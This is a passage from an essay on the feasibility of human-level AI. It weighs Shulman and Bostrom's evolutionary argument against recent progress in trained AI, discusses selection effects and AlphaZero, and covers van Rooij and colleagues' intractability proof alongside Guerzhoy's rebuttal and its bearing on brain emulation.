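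These failures hardly count against human-level AI as defined here, because an average person couldn't invent a training method either. They matter more for Good's intelligence explosion, which requires machines that are skilled at designing machines. They also suggest that, for now, human researchers will have to do much of the work to close the remaining gap. But Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast and say recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

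### From evolution's success to engineers' success

The argument from problem difficulty depends on the premise that if human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom left open whether this premise was true. They suggested that computer scientists could investigate how easily other programming methods reproduce what evolution designed.

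Progress in AI since then has amounted to many such tests. Trained networks can now recognize objects, understand speech, hold conversations and write software. The results on language and abstract reasoning are especially useful because convergent evolution provides no direct evidence about the step from clever animals to humans. Engineers have reproduced much of the ability gained in that step, by a different method and in a few decades.

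Trained networks also provide evidence about why the search succeeds. Shulman and Bostrom interpret the argument from problem difficulty as the claim that a search through the space of possible programs can find an intelligent one without too much trouble. This depends partly on whether a series of small improvements leads to good designs. Nobody knew in 2012 that such paths existed, but the success of gradient descent, which works by making small improvements, shows that they do, at least for large networks with plenty of human data.

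AI progress is strong evidence that engineers had a smooth path, but weaker evidence that evolution did. Engineers change the numbers in a network, whereas evolution changes genes, which affect behavior only through the growth of a body and brain. A design such as the wheel can be easy for engineers to reach and almost impossible for evolution.

Shulman and Bostrom warned that too much confidence in engineers would make the evolutionary argument pointless, and progress in AI is bringing that situation closer. In the earlier example, there was a 40% chance that evolution needed extraordinary luck. Engineers had a 90% chance of success if it didn't and a 30% chance if it did, for a total of 66%. Learning for certain that evolution needed no such luck would have raised the total by 24 percentage points. If progress in AI raises the two chances to 97% and 90%, the total becomes about 94%, and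 the same discovery would add only about 3 points. These figures are invented, but in general, how hard intelligence was to evolve matters less when there is better direct evidence about what engineers can do.

The evolutionary argument may still be useful for the abilities that AI lacks. Learning from experience and skillful control of a body are among trained AI's weakest abilities compared with people, and both evolved separately in crows and octopuses. The animal evidence suggests that learning from experience isn't very hard to produce, and trained AI suggests the same about language. Together they leave fewer possible sources of extraordinary difficulty, though they don't prove that engineers can combine everything in one system.

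### Does the selection effect apply to AI?

People would exist whether or not engineers could build capable AI. If machines could not reproduce language, researchers would have tried, failed and reported the failure. Their success is therefore ordinary evidence, like the discovery of sonar in bats, and people can use it even if they reject the Self-Indication Assumption.

Shulman and Bostrom note that finding sonar on Earth shows only that it evolves easily given the background conditions, which include everything that had to happen before there were observers. If complex animals are a one-in-a-trillion accident, sonar might be common on planets that have them and absent everywhere else. The same qualification applies to AI, where the background conditions include human brains and the enormous amount of text people have written.

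One objection is that trained systems learn from the work of evolved humans, so they may inherit the results of a lucky step without repeating it. Shulman raises a similar doubt about clever animals, which may all have inherited a lucky brain design from their common ancestor. The same reasoning applies to AI if human text is an unusually good starting point for a learning machine.

Suppose that symbolic language evolves on only one in 10^20 planets with life. Every civilization that trains AI will be on one of those rare planets and will have plenty of text to train it on. Its engineers may then find that machines learn language easily, but under this objection they can't infer from that how hard it was for language to evolve.

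Trained AI systems' reliance on human-written text doesn't block the inference to human-level AI, because engineers have that text. If the question is whether people can build such a machine, there is no reason to require that they do it without books. Human children don't meet that standard either, since they learn language and most of what they know from other people.

The objection has more force if text captures only part of what evolution achieved. People write down their conclusions, but they rarely describe how they keep their balance or learn from a single mistake, and often they couldn't. If the lucky step gave humans a better way of learning, a network trained on text might imitate the results for a while and then stop improving. That could explain why the systems have trouble learning from experience, but the cause could also be an ordinary engineering problem that researchers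 haven't solved yet. Improvement doesn't appear to have stopped on the Remote Labor Index, where scores rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

Systems that learn without human examples are a better test of how much the inheritance matters. DeepMind's AlphaZero, from 2017, started with only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and became better than any human at all three within a day by playing against itself. A machine can therefore reach superhuman skill without inheriting any human knowledge of strategy. But people designed the learning method, and AlphaZero learned only games with fixed rules and a clear winner, which would not help it hold a conversation.

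Many newer training methods, including the one in Owen and Bye's test, also let a model learn from its own attempts. These methods usually start with a network that has already learned from human text, so they reduce the dependence on human examples but don't remove it. The systems with the broadest abilities have also learned the most from human examples. A machine that developed broad abilities in a simulated world, without any human text, would be much stronger evidence that intelligence is easy to find from scratch.

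### A proof that learning human-like behavior is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that training on human data can't produce human-level AI in practice, however impressive the results look. They present a mathematical proof. If it is sound and applies to real AI, engineers face a task that is extremely difficult even if evolution found intelligence easy.

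The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She has to use these examples to find a program, no longer than some fixed limit, that chooses human-like behavior in new situations.

van Rooij and colleagues make her task easy in several ways. The examples contain no errors, she can use any learning method that exists or ever will, and a suitable program definitely exists. Her program only has to do slightly better than chance. For example, if there are 100 possible behaviors and a person might show any of five in a given situation, a random choice is right 5% of the time, and the program has to beat 5% by a small margin. The method doesn't have to succeed every time either, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

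They prove that the task is intractable. A task is tractable if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of its size n, here the number of bits needed to describe a situation. When n = 100, n^3 steps is a million, while 2^n steps is about 10^30.

The proof shows that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown to be intractable in 2022:

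1. In Hirahara's problem, someone supplies strings of n bits, each with a label of 0 or 1. They promise that either a short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which is true.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Treat each string as a situation and its label as the human behavior, and run her method on them.
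3. Test the resulting program on new strings. If it does clearly better than a coin toss, a perfect program must exist. If repeated attempts all fail, there is almost certainly no such program.
4. This would solve Hirahara's problem quickly, which is impossible on the usual assumptions of computer science. So Dr. Ingenia can't have a fast method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only in undemanding tests. They expect such systems to make errors in exponentially many situations, however much their scores improve. They also reject the idea of modeling the mind one ability at a time, because an easy way to assemble the parts would again solve the intractable problem.

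### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the flaw in the second step. The labels in Hirahara's problem can follow any pattern that a fast program can generate, including patterns designed to look random, as in cryptography. A method that solved the problem would have to handle all of them. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on human behavior, which is highly structured; for example, people's chess moves follow the rules of the game. The proof shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can generate, but it doesn't show that no fast method can learn human behavior.

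Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would also rule out tasks computers can already do. If we replace human behavior in the proof with the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of images, it would show that no computer can learn to label them, but networks learned to do this in 2012. The proof would even show that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

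To repair the proof, someone would need to describe human behavior mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. They would also need to consider inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more easily than others. For example, networks designed for images learn quickly from photographs because their structure suits that kind of data. No method is best for every possible pattern, but one may suit human behavior very well.

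One could try to repair the argument by finding some part of human behavior that is as hard to learn as a cipher. People can carry out complicated procedures, so their behavior may include examples of arbitrary algorithms. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small and people use pen and paper for long calculations. If the examples include the written steps, the procedure is much easier to learn.

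Guerzhoy's reply shows only that the theorem leaves open whether human behavior can be learned, but that is enough to remove the theorem as an obstacle to the evolutionary argument. Children learn human-like behavior from a limited number of examples, so some learning system with a suitable bias can do it. Evolution produced that bias, and engineers would have to find one that works about as well.

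The main text of van Rooij and colleagues' paper doesn't address how evolution produced human minds, and mentions evolvability only as one of the things computational models can help assess. Evolution's success wouldn't contradict their theorem, because evolution never had to match a given set of examples. It kept whatever helped animals reproduce, and human behavior was the result. It may also have needed a great deal of luck or computation. But engineers don't have to match a set of examples either, which gives them another way to avoid the theorem's limit, because human-level AI has to be as capable as a person but doesn't have to act like one. For example, a chess program can play better than anyone alive and still fail Dr. Ingenia's test because it plays moves no human would consider.

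### What trained AI means for the emulation argument

The theorem also doesn't apply to brain emulation, because Dr. Ingenia sees only what people do. Someone with a detailed brain scan has information about the mechanism that produces the behavior, so they don't have to infer the mechanism from examples.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) makes a broader objection that does apply. It argues that human-level AI is impossible because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system that would have to be modeled. It rejects the reply that brains are physical systems and computers can in principle reproduce anything a physical system does. That reply is close to Chalmers's reason for thinking people can emulate brains. The paper also objects to treating higher benchmark scores as progress toward general intelligence.

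The warning about scores is reasonable where a test covers only a narrow range of tasks. But if intelligence means what a system can do, as it does here, then doing well on a wide enough range of tasks is intelligence, not just a sign of it. The claim about modeling is a more serious problem for emulation than for trained AI, since networks learned to converse even though nobody has an adequate mathematical model of a human speaker.

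Trained AI gives some support to the emulation argument's first premise, that the brain is a machine. Some critics thought that understanding language or solving unfamiliar problems required something no machine could have, and ordinary computers now do a good deal of both. But trained AI gives almost no support to the premise that people will be able to emulate the brain. A trained network is a simulation, not an emulation, and van Rooij and colleagues are right on this point to warn against confusing the two.

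Trained AI systems also take away one of the emulation argument's main attractions, which was that engineers could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. Engineers can train networks without a theory of thought too, and they don't need a brain scan.
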